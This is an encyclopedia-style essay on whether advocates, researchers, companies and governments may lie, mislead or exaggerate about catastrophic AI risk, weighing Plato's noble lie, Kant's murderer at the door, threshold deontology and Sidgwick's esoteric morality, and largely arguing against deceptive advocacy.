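# Noble Lies and Strategic Dishonesty about Catastrophic AI Risk

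## What counts as a noble lie, and what could be misstated about AI risk

A noble lie is a falsehood told to the public for what the teller believes is the public's own good. The phrase comes from Plato's *Republic* (fourth century BC), in which Socrates designs an ideal city and proposes persuading its citizens of an invented story about their origins. Officials and campaigners have been tempted to tell such lies in war, medicine and public health. The same temptation now arises over artificial intelligence (AI), because many people who build or study AI systems see some chance that AI will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. That chance is usually called catastrophic AI risk.

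Suppose a researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within twenty years at 10 percent. (The numbers in this and the other made-up cases are only illustrations.) She has told legislators this, and they moved on to the next item. She suspects that "more likely than not" would have held their attention. A made-up story about a near-disaster in a laboratory might have held it too. Or she could understate her concern by leaving out extinction and talking only about fraud and job losses, because people who don't take extinction seriously will listen to that.

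Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, pose her problem bluntly in a forum post, asking whether you should be honest if you think honesty makes doom more likely. They answer yes, partly because a lie harms potential allies at random and partly because it makes lying more acceptable to everyone nearby. Others in the field think being honest does make them less effective. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligent AI, writes in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people regularly call him an idealist trying to avoid a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. To settle this disagreement, it helps to know first which of the researcher's options are lies, because several are not.

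### Lying, misleading, withholding and shading

The traditional definition of lying, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four parts: a person makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone else, and intends them to believe it is true. The statement can be addressed to a general audience, as in an opinion column, and it doesn't have to convince anyone to count as a lie. Our researcher lies if she tells a committee that she thinks extinction is more likely than not when she does not think so.

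Misleading means deliberately causing a false belief through true statements, emphasis or implication. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him last night. An AI company's spokesperson would also be misleading if he were asked whether a new model ever deceived its testers and replied that it passed every test in the published safety report, knowing that the company had left out the test it failed. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, a review of a book by the philosopher Jennifer Saul, discusses the best-known political case, in which Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky was strictly true but gave the false impression that nothing improper had ever happened between them. Saul observes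 in the book that everybody accepts the distinction between lying and misleading, but people dispute whether misleading is morally any better.

Withholding means leaving unsaid something one believes, whether or not anyone has asked about it. An advocate withholds if she spends an hour with a minister on AI-assisted fraud and never mentions extinction, which worries her far more. On the traditional definition she cannot have lied, because lying requires a statement, but she may still have deceived him. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, in remarks collected as *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberate withholding as deception where it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. If the minister leaves thinking that fraud is her main concern, as she intended, her silence has misled him just as a misleading statement would have. She can also withhold without misleading him, for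 example by keeping quiet about how to build a weapon because the details could help someone build it.

Shading is stating a risk as higher, lower, more certain or less certain than one believes it to be, and exaggeration is shading upwards. The researcher, who puts the risk at 10 percent, exaggerates if she says on camera that it is "something like one in four". A laboratory head who privately agrees with her estimate shades downwards by calling the danger "vanishingly small". Some shading is also lying. Shading is always lying when the speaker gives a figure, because if the researcher says "I think it is one in four", she believes that statement is false.

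Claims without numbers are harder to classify. If she simply announces that AI will kill us all, she is asserting something she thinks has a 90 percent chance of being false. The encyclopedia notes that some philosophers count a statement as a lie when the speaker believes it is probably false. Seana Shiffrin goes further and says that people lie when they assert without qualification a claim they are agnostic about. Saul's definition, however, exempts hyperbole and metaphor and requires a "warranting context", roughly a setting in which saying something means vouching for it. Those limits could exempt a placard at a march, but not testimony to a parliament.

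A subtler case arises when a speaker expects her audience to discount what she says. Suppose the researcher believes the risk is 10 percent but tells legislators it is 20, because she thinks they halve every number they hear from someone worried about AI. The encyclopedia describes something close to this, in which a speaker tells a distrustful hearer an untruth so that he arrives at the truth. On the traditional definition this is not a lie, because the speaker does not want him to believe what she says. Rival definitions count an intention to deceive the hearer about what the speaker believes. On those definitions, the researcher is lying if she wants the legislators to take 20 percent as her sincere view and lower it because they think she is too gloomy. The tactic also misleads any legislator who does not discount her number, since he comes away believing the risk is twice what she thinks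 it is.

None of these words applies to a sincere mistake. In the encyclopedia's example, George says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and believes it, so he has not lied even though he is wrong. Likewise, an engineer who predicted in good faith in 2023 that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2025 was wrong but did not lie. A true statement can also be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He is sure the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. An official who believes the danger from AI is grave and tells the public there is none has also lied, even if it turns out that there never was any danger.

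California has written a similar distinction into law. Its SB 53, enacted in 2025, forbids developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models in existence at a given time) to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. According to *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The reasonableness condition matters because people find it easier to persuade others of something once they have persuaded themselves, and a campaigner or an executive can reach a convenient belief simply by never checking it. Stating such a belief is not lying, but it is still a fault, and a test of sincerity alone would not cover it.

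### Plato's noble lie

Near the end of Book 3 of the *Republic* (414b–415d), Socrates asks whether the founders of his city could invent one noble lie that would persuade ideally the rulers, or failing them the rest of the city. He has just divided the city into rulers, soldiers called auxiliaries, and a third class of farmers and craftsmen. He hesitates for several lines before telling the lie.

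The story has two parts. In the first, the citizens are to believe that their upbringing and education were a kind of dream, and that they were really under the earth the whole time. The earth formed them there, along with their weapons and tools, and sent them up when they were complete, as a mother would. They must therefore defend the land and treat one another as brothers. In the second part, the myth of the metals, a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into the auxiliaries, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Because the metals do not always pass from parent to child, the god's first command to the rulers is to examine the young. They must send a child of their own down to the workers without pity if its soul contains bronze or iron, and promote a worker's child whose soul contains gold or silver. The story also includes an oracle that the city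 will fall when a guardian of iron or bronze guards it.

Plato's text does not fit well with the modern idea of a noble lie as something a knowing few tell the ignorant many. Socrates says he will try to persuade the rulers and the soldiers first, and then the rest of the city. Glaucon, who is talking with him, doubts that anyone could convince the first generation, but thinks their sons and later generations might come to believe the story. *The Ethics and Politics of the 'Noble Lie'* (Barney, 2022) argues from the order in which Socrates would persuade people that the story mainly addresses the elite, and that its chief purpose is to make rulers stop favouring their own children, which they will find extraordinarily hard.

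Socrates had already defended some lies earlier. In Paul Shorey's translation, *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), he says that everyone hates falsehood in the soul, meaning ignorance about the things that matter most, but that falsehood in words can be useful. It is useful against enemies, in tales about a past that nobody knows, and when friends are about to do wrong out of "madness or folly", where it can avert the evil "as a medicine". Barney puts the noble lie under this last use. A little later Socrates argues that, since medicine is for physicians, only the rulers may lie for the benefit of the state, and a private person who lies to them does something worse than a patient who deceives a doctor.

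The worried researcher may well see herself as the friend with the medicine. By Plato's rule, though, she is the patient. She holds no office, the people she wants to deceive include her rulers, and in his city they would punish her for it. The comparison also assumes a doctor who knows what is wrong. Plato's rulers turn out, later in the dialogue, to be philosophers whose long training gives them knowledge of the good. No speaker on AI has anything like that standing, and the specialists disagree about how ill the patient is. (Whether a policy of lying would survive being explained to the people it deceives, the publicity test, is a further difficulty.)

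Scholars disagree about whether "lie" is the right word. The Greek word *pseudos* covers any falsehood, deliberate or not, and some translators prefer "falsehood" or "fiction". Francis Cornford wrote "bold flight of invention". But Schofield (2007), in *The Noble Lie*, thinks "lie" is exactly right. He also reports a suggestion that *gennaios*, the word translated as "noble", could colloquially suggest a massive, no-doubt-about-it lie, much like "grand" in "grand larceny". In a later chapter of the same title (2023), he says the lie is useful because it can lead those who believe it to love their community beyond any calculation of self-interest.

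Rowett (2015), in *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie*, reads the passage in almost the opposite way. On her account, the "birth" in the story is when young people finish their schooling and become citizens, at about eighteen or twenty, and the metals are the aptitudes they show by then. She takes the story to mean that ability rather than parentage should decide a person's work, which she says Plato believed. In her reading, Socrates hesitates because an audience used to inherited privilege will hate to hear this. Rowett insists that the rulers must believe the story themselves, since otherwise they would be governing by deception. She grants that it is literally false, because nobody grew up underground, but says the rulers will recognise it as a metaphor for something they know.

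In *A New Interpretation of the Noble Lie*, Gonda points out that Socrates asks for one lie but tells two logically independent tales. Gonda holds that the brotherhood of the earthborn is the lie and that the hierarchy of metals is true for Plato's best city. His evidence is that Glaucon remarks on the falsehood directly after the first tale, before he has heard about the metals, and Socrates does not correct him. Barney reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She argues that the earthborn story is false even as allegory, because it credits nature with bonds that the city's own customs and myths create.

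The dispute matters beyond translation because anyone who invents a fact to convey a real worry could try a similar defence. An advocate might tell a committee that an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory last spring. She made the story up, but she believes that such escapes are coming and that the story conveys the danger better than any argument. She could hardly say, with Rowett, that her myth carries a truth, because Rowett's rulers believe what they teach, in the sense in which they understand it, and she does not believe her story in any sense. Her case is closer to the reading of Plato in *Beneficial Falsehoods in the Republic*, where Baima and Paytas accept that the rulers' lies give citizens false beliefs and find the justification in the sound ethical commitments those beliefs support. To use that defence, she would have to argue that her lie was justified.

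### Who is speaking, and which way they lean

Most of what the public hears about AI risk comes from advocates, researchers, companies and governments, and each has reasons to distort the truth. Those reasons seldom all favor the same distortion.

Advocates have a reason to exaggerate AI risk, because alarm attracts attention, and a reason to understate it, because they need to look sane to the people they lobby. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might perhaps help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he had much bigger worries, including that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and that this might start in as little as three years. The anecdote shows that the temptation to understate is real, but it is weak evidence of how common such timidity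 is, since it is a single story from a man who wants advocates to be blunter.

Researchers have long overstated both the promise and the dangers of AI. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces their bold predictions back to the field's early days and blames vague core theory and the temptation to exploit the economic and political turmoil around AI. A dramatic claim can bring funding and an audience. But a scientist whose colleagues dismiss extinction from AI as science fiction, or whose employer sells the technology, has good reason not to disclose that she puts the risk at, say, 10 percent.

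Companies have an obvious incentive to understate the risk, since admitting danger invites regulation and lawsuits and makes customers nervous. They also have an incentive to overstate it, because investors may take a warning that a product could end the world as a sign that the product is powerful. Or they may prefer to say nothing. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that a ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives firms a reason to avoid the subject, because a court might later call what they say misleading. The good-faith exemption weakens that objection without removing it, since a cautious lawyer would still rather not rely on the exemption.

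Governments may play a danger down to prevent panic, to protect an industry they are counting on, or to avoid admitting that they have no plan. They may play it up to justify a budget, new powers or a race with a rival state. Individual politicians may also say what they think their supporters want to hear. When Soares tells stories like the one about the dinner, some listeners reply that this is probably all the officials are doing. If so, the official at the dinner was expressing more concern than they felt.

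Estimates of AI risk are unusually hard to check. If a doctor halves the known death rate of an operation, other doctors can look up the real figure, but nobody can look up the chance that AI kills everyone. Informed people's estimates run from close to zero to above 95 percent, which is Soares's own figure, and no experiment will settle the matter in time. An outsider therefore cannot detect a misstatement by comparing a speaker's number with the true one. The speaker can be honest or dishonest only about what she believes, how firmly she believes it, and why, including whether she worked the number out or borrowed it from people she trusts. Some related claims, such as how many experts agree with her or what a model did in a given trial, are easier to test, and the ordinary standards for facts apply to them.

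At least one group that tries to persuade policymakers says it holds itself to this standard. In a forum discussion titled *Don't religions sort of centrally try to get you to believe known-to-be-false claims?*, a staff member writes that the group plans its messages strategically and tests them on volunteers, but aims to state its actual beliefs and uncertainties frankly. By this standard, the researcher with the 10 percent estimate would give the legislators that number, tell them it could easily be 3 or 30, and mention that some well-informed colleagues think she is wrong.

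## Asking whether a catastrophe can ever justify a lie

The researcher with the 10 percent estimate might accept that giving legislators her real number is the honest choice and still ask why honesty should matter much when eight billion lives are at stake. Most people think it is right to lie to a murderer who is looking for his victim. She could argue that if a lie can be right when it saves one person, a lie that saves everyone must be right too. Her argument depends on why the lie to the murderer is permissible, if it is, and philosophers have explained that in very different ways.

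### The murderer and the friend

In *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025), Jens Timmermann traces the example to the Hebrew Bible and Xenophon, and compares its place in eighteenth-century debate to that of trolley problems now. It became famous through a quarrel that began in 1796, when Benjamin Constant, a French politician and writer, published *Des réactions politiques*, a pamphlet attacking an unnamed "German philosopher" for his views on lying. A German translation followed in 1797. Wood (2012), introducing *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy (1797)*, reports that the translation's apparent editor added a note saying that Constant had told him the philosopher was Immanuel Kant.

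Constant argued in his pamphlet that a duty to tell the truth, taken alone and without exceptions, would make society impossible. As proof, he cited a German philosopher who had gone so far as to call it a crime to lie to murderers who ask whether the friend they are chasing is in your house. But Constant thought abandoning the duty would destroy society just as surely, so he looked for a middle principle to connect it to real cases. He found one in the idea that every duty corresponds to somebody's right. He concluded that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

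Constant's principle gives the answer most people want about the murderer, but it is dangerously permissive in other cases. Suppose the researcher expects that the legislators would relax if they heard "10 percent," and that people would die as a result. By Constant's principle, the legislators have no right to her number. Any speaker who predicts that the truth will do harm can reach the same conclusion about any audience, without anyone else checking the prediction.

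Kant replied within the year, in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He considers a householder who cannot avoid answering yes or no. He rejects the phrase "a right to the truth", because truth is not a possession that can be granted to one person and refused to another. He argues that people do control whether they say what they believe, and that they owe this truthfulness to everyone. Kant grants that the householder's lie does not wrong the murderer, who is unjustly forcing him to answer. But it wrongs mankind in general, because it undermines, as far as one lie can, trust in statements and the force of contracts.

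Kant also makes an argument about consequences. If the householder truthfully says that his friend is inside, the friend may already have slipped out, or the neighbours may catch the murderer while he searches. If the householder lies and says the friend has left, the friend may in fact have left unnoticed, and the murderer may meet him on the road and kill him. Kant holds that the liar must then answer for the death, even in court and even if he could not have foreseen it. He considers any harm that follows from telling the truth an accident, for which the householder is not responsible.

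Timmermann adds some history that makes this look less like the considered rule of a lifetime. Kant had never defended an absolute duty of truthfulness in print before Constant accused him of it, and in lectures in the 1770s he had allowed untrue statements in certain extreme cases. (Neither man mentions a door, either.)

### Lying in self-defence

In *The Right to Lie* (1986), Christine Korsgaard applies two of Kant's own moral tests to the lie to the murderer and gets opposite answers. The first, the Formula of Universal Law, permits a person to act only on a principle that everyone could follow. On Korsgaard's practical reading, an action passes if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone in those circumstances did it. Borrowing money on a false promise fails, because lenders would stop believing such promises if everyone short of cash made them. Most lies fail in the same way.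 The lie to the murderer passes because he is hiding his purpose and assumes the householder doesn't know he is a murderer. He would therefore believe what he heard even if everyone always lied to murderers.

The other test is the Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard takes this to rule out any action to which the other person cannot possibly assent. Nobody can assent to a lie in the ordinary way, because a lie only works on someone who does not know it is one. If a lender sees through a false promise and hands over the money anyway, she is making a gift rather than accepting the promise. The liar treats the hearer's reason as a tool for producing the result he wants. Every lie fails this test, including the lie to the murderer. Much that isn't lying also fails it, such as leaving out a fact or emphasizing a detail to ensure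 the reaction one wants.

Korsgaard reconciles the two answers by putting the tests on different levels, adapting John Rawls's distinction between principles for a just society and principles for dealing with injustice. The Formula of Humanity is the ideal to live up to from day to day. Where living up to it would make someone "a tool of evil", it becomes a goal to work towards, and the Formula of Universal Law sets the limit that nobody may cross. The householder may therefore lie, because the murderer is trying to use her honesty as his instrument and she may resist deceit or force with the same. Korsgaard counts it as a virtue of the argument that his wicked purpose alone does not give her this right, since otherwise people could lie to anyone whose aims they thought bad.

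The researcher's exaggeration fails at both levels. Legislators know that she is worried about AI and that worried people have reason to inflate their numbers. If everyone in her position doubled the figure, legislators would learn to halve it, and doubling would achieve nothing. The legislators also aren't deceiving or coercing her. She may find them complacent, but on Korsgaard's account people are entitled to the facts even if they use them badly.

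In *Lying, Deception and Kant* (2001), Alexander Pruss objects that Korsgaard's argument does not justify even the lie she set out to defend, because it works only if the murderer conceals what he is. The Gestapo knew that everyone knew what they wanted with Jews in hiding, so the argument fails in the case where people feel most certain that lying was right. Timmermann makes a related complaint. He notes that in the traditional story the pursuer bursts in with a drawn sword, and asks why an honest murderer should get more truth than a sly one. Korsgaard gives a partial answer in a footnote, where she says that the householder should refuse to reply if the murderer announces his purpose, but may lie if he extorts a reply by force. That would cover the Gestapo, but it rests her case more on self-defence than on universal law, and she does not explain how a lie that every murderer would expect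 can stay within the limit that nobody may cross.

Pruss himself is willing to say that lying is always wrong. He compares it to treason, because a liar invites the hearer's trust by vouching for a statement and betrays that trust in the same act. He thinks Kant is wrong to condemn all other deception on the same grounds. Suppose a woman running from a killer drops her handkerchief on the left-hand road and takes the right-hand one. She deceives him, but she has vouched for nothing, so he has no cause to feel betrayed. An absolutist about lying could therefore still permit deception in an emergency. But this reasoning does little to excuse an advocate who misleads a minister with carefully chosen true facts instead of lying, because the advocate, unlike the woman, is asking to be trusted.

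### Whom the lie wrongs

Varden (2010) explains Kant's seemingly evasive claim that the lie wrongs nobody in particular, and yet everybody, by turning to the Doctrine of Right, the part of his philosophy that deals with law and enforceable rights. She argues that the essay concerns what a court should do, not what a good person would do. In law, as Kant sees it, speaking to people does not by itself deprive them of anything, because they can decide whether to believe what they hear. A private lie violates someone's rights only when it damages their reputation or cheats them in a contract. The murderer has no right to the householder's information, so the lie does not violate his rights. But people could not deal with one another on rightful terms if lying were permitted, and in that sense the liar does wrong in general, which Kant calls a formal wrong.

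Varden also explains why a liar should be liable for consequences he didn't foresee. Suppose a visitor asks a local man for directions, and the man lies and sends him into a rough district, where he is robbed. The local didn't intend the robbery, but by deceiving the visitor he became partly responsible for what the visitor did next. On this account, if the householder tells the murderer the truth, the murderer alone is responsible for the crime.

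Varden treats lies to or by a public authority separately, because a public authority represents everyone. She argues that an official who deceives the people about her office's actions has substituted her private judgement for the public's and corrupted the office. A science minister who buried her department's alarming test results to calm investors would fit that description, and so would one who inflated them to win a bigger budget. A researcher who lies to a parliamentary committee wrongs everyone the committee represents. Varden makes an exception for lies to Nazi officers, arguing that a regime that stripped people of their basic rights was not a public authority. That exception does not cover a government that is merely slow or careless about AI.

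Even when a lie is allowed as an exception, it leaves something to regret. In her *Kant Lexicon* entry, *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, Varden writes that people who lied to Nazi soldiers still committed a formal wrong, and had to learn to live with having had no way to avoid doing wrong.

Karin Nisenbaum finds this reading truer to Kant's text than Korsgaard's but no better at protecting the friend. In *Getting at the Root of Evil* (2025), she objects that Kant says nothing about the murderer already destroying the conditions of lawful life. She prefers Johann Gottlieb Fichte's 1798 answer. Fichte also forbids the lie, but his householder tells the murderer that he is owed no answer, that he seems to intend something evil and should give it up, and that otherwise the householder will take the victim's side. Fichte suspected that philosophers who see no alternative to lying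 are really afraid for their own safety. That seems unfair to a householder facing an armed man. It is a fairer challenge to the researcher, who could tell the committee directly that it is being reckless and would risk little more than not being invited back.

Kant argues that lies undermine contracts. Timmermann calls this argument "woefully inadequate" and says Kant took it from Johann David Michaelis, a Göttingen theologian who had published it in 1750. The argument does seem weak here, because one lie to one murderer does not noticeably reduce people's trust in statements generally. It would be stronger against a false alarm on national television, which would affect how far millions of people trust the next scientist they hear.

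### One chance in a million

A more direct way to defend the lie is to count lives. Threshold deontologists hold that a moral constraint binds until the harm of keeping it passes some very high level, after which consequences determine what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of a threshold between two lives and a thousand, which would forbid torturing an innocent person to save two people from a hidden nuclear device but allow it to save a thousand. Some versions use a sliding scale, on which a smaller disaster can justify a less serious wrong. Most lies are less serious than torture, so saving fewer lives would be enough to justify them.

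Kant endorsed the absolutist alternative, "do justice though the world perish". When the threat is human extinction, the saying applies literally, and very few people would let everyone die to avoid telling one lie that was certain to save them. It is therefore hard to deny that lying is justified above some threshold of harm, as long as the lie is certain to work.

No lie about AI is certain to work, so the natural way to weigh one is by the expected number of lives it saves, which is the number of people at stake multiplied by the chance that the lie saves them. If, for illustration, the threshold for lying is 1,000 expected lives, any lie with a better than one-in-eight-million chance of saving 8 billion people would pass. Someone could claim such odds for a made-up quotation in a newspaper column, a doctored chart in a briefing, or an invented anecdote told to the right person. If 1,000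 expected lives are also enough to justify torture, the same calculation would justify torture for a one-in-eight-million chance of saving those 8 billion people.

Raising the threshold to a million expected lives means the lie needs a one in 8,000 chance of saving everyone alive, but anyone who also counts future generations can lower the required probability as far as they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses the general problem as fanaticism, roughly the view that any sure good is worth giving up for a minuscule chance of a sufficiently enormous one. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value is a fanatic in this sense. The expected-value case for lying is also much weaker than it looks, because a lie with one chance in a million of saving everyone may have two chances in a million of setting off a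 panic or arms race that kills them, and nobody can estimate either probability.

An obvious repair is to count a lie as justified only if it will probably avert the disaster. Critics find probability cut-offs arbitrary, and Barrington, in *Deontological decision theory* (2022), adds that ignoring unlikely possibilities makes decisions depend on how one describes the world. Suppose someone ignores every danger below one in 1,000. A one-in-200 chance that AI kills everyone exceeds her cut-off, but if she divides it into ten equally likely routes to extinction, each has a one-in-2,000 chance and she ignores them all. Barrington also notes that she would become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

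These are good reasons to take small chances of extinction into account when choosing precautions, but they have less force against a rule about when one may wrong somebody. The researcher can worry about a one-in-a-million danger, study it and ask for money to reduce it without thinking that it entitles her to deceive people. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a useful comparison with seatbelts. A seatbelt matters very little on any single drive, but the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, so wearing one can be a sensible policy given the total risk. The post denies that this supports arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff. Wearing a seatbelt also differs from lying in that it doesn't use anybody else.

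Another repair is to cap the value of the lives saved. Suppose that saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 points, and that a particular lie does 1 point of harm. To be justified, the lie then needs at least a 1 percent chance of success, even if the whole future depends on it. A one-in-a-million chance is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a point. This handles the researcher's case. The drawback is that each further life counts for less the more people one has already saved, which is hard to justify.

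Necessity matters at least as much as probability. The householder has to say yes or no at once, and silence would give his friend away. The researcher has months, and she can publish her reasoning, bring colleagues who agree with her, find a more receptive legislator or come back next session. The benefit of her lie is only the chance of success it adds beyond the best of these honest options, and that added chance will usually be far smaller than the one she imagines when she thinks of the lie as saving the world.

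Some philosophers would drop thresholds altogether. Korsgaard objects that nobody can say how bad "very bad" consequences must be, and that once very bad results excuse a lie, it is unclear why slightly bad ones don't. Timmermann has a similar worry in *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie* (2025), the first book devoted to Kant's essay. According to Sánchez Polo's review, *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths* (2026), Timmermann concludes that anyone who relaxes absolute constraints risks drawing arbitrary lines or sliding into consequentialism. The line is arbitrary, but a rule that requires a probable rescue, real necessity and no honest alternative can be vague in borderline cases and still clear in others. It permits the lie to the murderer, at least when the householder has good reason to think it will work, and rules out the doubled estimate wherever exactly one puts the line.

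### Who is at the door

Some deceptions about AI resemble the lie to the murderer. Suppose a man asks a biologist whether a change an AI system suggested would make a virus spread more easily, and she has good reason to think he wants to release it. He is the source of the danger and wants her help in creating it. If he is hiding his purpose, even Korsgaard's narrow permission to lie applies. Few people would blame the biologist for replying that the change would ruin the virus, even though she believes it would work.

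But she could usually just refuse. Refusing to help with a weapon normally reveals nothing, whereas the murderer can infer from the householder's silence where to look. She needs to lie only when refusing would confirm that the method works. She may also be wrong about the man. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith describe two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman who may shoot only those who are doing it on purpose. Suppose he may shoot a skier whenever the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10 percent, and for each of them it is 8 percent. He may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 15 percent, so it seems he may not shoot both.

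Someone who answers suspicious letters for a living faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. If she lies to twenty correspondents, each with a 5 percent chance of being a harmless student, she has about a 64 percent chance of deceiving at least one student. Misinforming a student is a far smaller wrong than shooting a skier, so she can tolerate more risk of it, but she can avoid that risk entirely by refusing to answer.

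If AI threatens everyone, it threatens voters too, so they are in the position of the friend in the house, not the man with the virus. An advocate who exaggerates the danger is like a householder who has seen the murderer with a knife but tells his friend it is a gun, to make sure the friend jumps out of the window. The friend might have judged the jump more dangerous than the knife, and it was his life at risk. Voters are also the people entitled to decide what their country does about AI, including how much they will give up for safety. Korsgaard reads Kant as saying that if you need someone's contribution to your end, you have to put the facts before her and ask for it, and that poor judgement does not disqualify her from deciding.

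The advocate may answer that voters' indifference endangers foreigners and future generations as well as themselves. This objection has some merit. But an indifferent voter has neither lied to her nor coerced her, so she cannot claim self-defence, and applying Constant's principle would depend on her own prediction of what the voter would do with the truth. She might also argue that a company is already deceiving the public about its models. At most, that would excuse deceiving the company, but a false alarm would deceive the people the company is already deceiving.

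Lying to people in danger is easiest to justify when they have no time to think. If the friend has frozen in terror, and the householder shouts that the murderer is on the stairs when he is still at the gate, the friend will probably thank the householder later. An AI emergency might one day be similar, with minutes to get people out of a building or machines off a network. But most of what advocates now ask for, such as licensing laws, testing requirements and treaties, takes months or years to decide, which leaves plenty of time to give people the real reasons.

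### When the false alarm goes wrong

Readers find Kant's story of the friend in the road the most absurd part of his essay, and its rule about blame is lopsided. Under that rule, the liar is responsible for a freak accident, but the truthful householder is excused for a murder he could foresee. Korsgaard says it seems grotesque for the householder to tell himself simply that he has done his part. Still, the coincidence is not as fanciful as it looks. Timmermann points out that much the same thing happens to the prisoner in Sartre's *The Wall*. He also quotes Michaelis's opposite advice to tell the murderer the truth because he will take it for a lie.

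Unforeseen results are a much more serious worry with a false alarm about AI, because the liar has to be right about more things. The householder needs to know where his friend is and to guess whether the murderer will believe him. The advocate who invents an AI's escape from a laboratory needs the danger to be real, the story to be believable, the frightened officials to do what she wants, and the honest version to have failed. If she is 80 percent sure of each, and they are independent, she should be only about 41 percent sure that all four hold.

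The officials' response is probably the least reliable step in the advocate's plan. If she tells them that an AI has escaped from a laboratory, they might close that laboratory, and the work might move to a rival that tests its models less carefully. Or they might decide that a system capable of escaping is a weapon, and start a secret military programme to build one before another country does. In either case her lie would have led to the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, like a lie that sends a murderer towards the friend it was meant to protect.

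She could cause the same disasters by honestly reporting a real escape. But then the officials would be responding to a real event, could examine records and consult other experts, and would share responsibility for a bad decision. Korsgaard holds that a speaker who appeals openly to other people's reason is responsible only for her part and they for theirs, while a liar makes herself responsible for the outcome. When a sincere prediction fails, as the engineer's did in 2025, anyone who heard the reasons can look for the mistake in them. If the escape is invented, the officials have no real evidence to examine, and only the advocate knows that, and she has every reason to keep quiet.

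## Asking whether the policy of deceiving could be made public

A campaigner can accept that exaggerating would achieve nothing if everyone did it, and still exaggerate because she knows that most of her colleagues don't. Because they report their real numbers, legislators take numbers more or less at face value, including her inflated one. Her plan works only while it stays secret. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether an action that is acceptable only in secret can be acceptable at all.

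### Sidgwick's secret morality

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), gave the best-known argument that it can. Sidgwick was a utilitarian, meaning he thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. He starts with an easy case, in which a man lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. The questioner has no business knowing, and if such lies make people distrust whatever anyone says about their vote, that only helps keep the ballot secret. Anyone in the man's position could lie for the same reasons, so Sidgwick treats the case as falling under a more detailed rule about lying, which a utilitarian would be glad to see everyone follow.

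The campaigner is in a different position, because she would not want others to follow her rule. Sidgwick finds nothing incoherent in this. He notes that an army marching over a bridge may break it, but nobody would say that a single traveller tends to break it. If everyone chose celibacy, the human race would end, yet it is permissible to stay celibate because most others plainly won't. He concludes that the belief that few people will imitate an act can be part of what makes it right.

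Sidgwick then explains why liars can rarely use this argument. Telling people that celibacy is permissible does not weaken their desire to marry. But people refrain from lying largely because they think it is wrong, and that conviction would weaken if everyone agreed that they could lie when they liked. A liar who depends on other people's honesty must avoid weakening it, so whether her lie is justified depends heavily on who knows about it. Sidgwick infers that it may be right to do, and privately recommend, what it would be wrong to advocate openly. With near-perfect secrecy, it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend to anyone. He adds that utilitarians should keep this conclusion fairly quiet too.

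Philosophers call a morality of this kind esoteric. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi, 2020) defines an esoteric theory as one that, if true, gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions.

Sidgwick would still have discouraged the campaigner. He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that approving a breach of a useful rule would do no harm on the whole, and that concealment usually damages a person's habit of truthfulness. He also observed that professions that relax an ordinary moral rule for themselves have usually done so for their members' convenience rather than the public's benefit. Advocacy groups could do the same, since an exaggeration that helps pass a safety law may also bring in donations.

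### The quarrel over Government House

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He meant that a utilitarian elite would run a society whose majority might not share its beliefs, and he thought nobody outside the elite had good reason to welcome this. He also doubted that people could live this way, because members of the elite would have to feel firmly committed to honesty in ordinary life while regarding that commitment, when they reflected on it, as a device for producing good results. Someone who chooses a number to frighten a committee may find it hard to estimate the risk impartially afterwards.

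In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick by arguing that if consequences determine whether an act is right, and secrecy changes the consequences, secrecy can sometimes make an act right. They accept that there are strong reasons to avoid esoteric morality in most, but not all, circumstances. Their view also allows for public disapproval of such acts. Sidgwick had already noted that it might be best for one person to do an act and for everyone else to blame her for it.

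Brad Hooker, whose theory they had criticised, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). Hooker judges acts by rules, and judges the rules by the consequences of people generally accepting them. He holds that moral rules must be suitable for people to know, teach and use to justify their behaviour to one another. A secret permission to lie fails that requirement however much good the lie does. Hooker has also argued that, since his opponents already agree that people should normally follow public rules when they make decisions, teach morality and blame others, it is natural to conclude that those rules also determine what is permissible.

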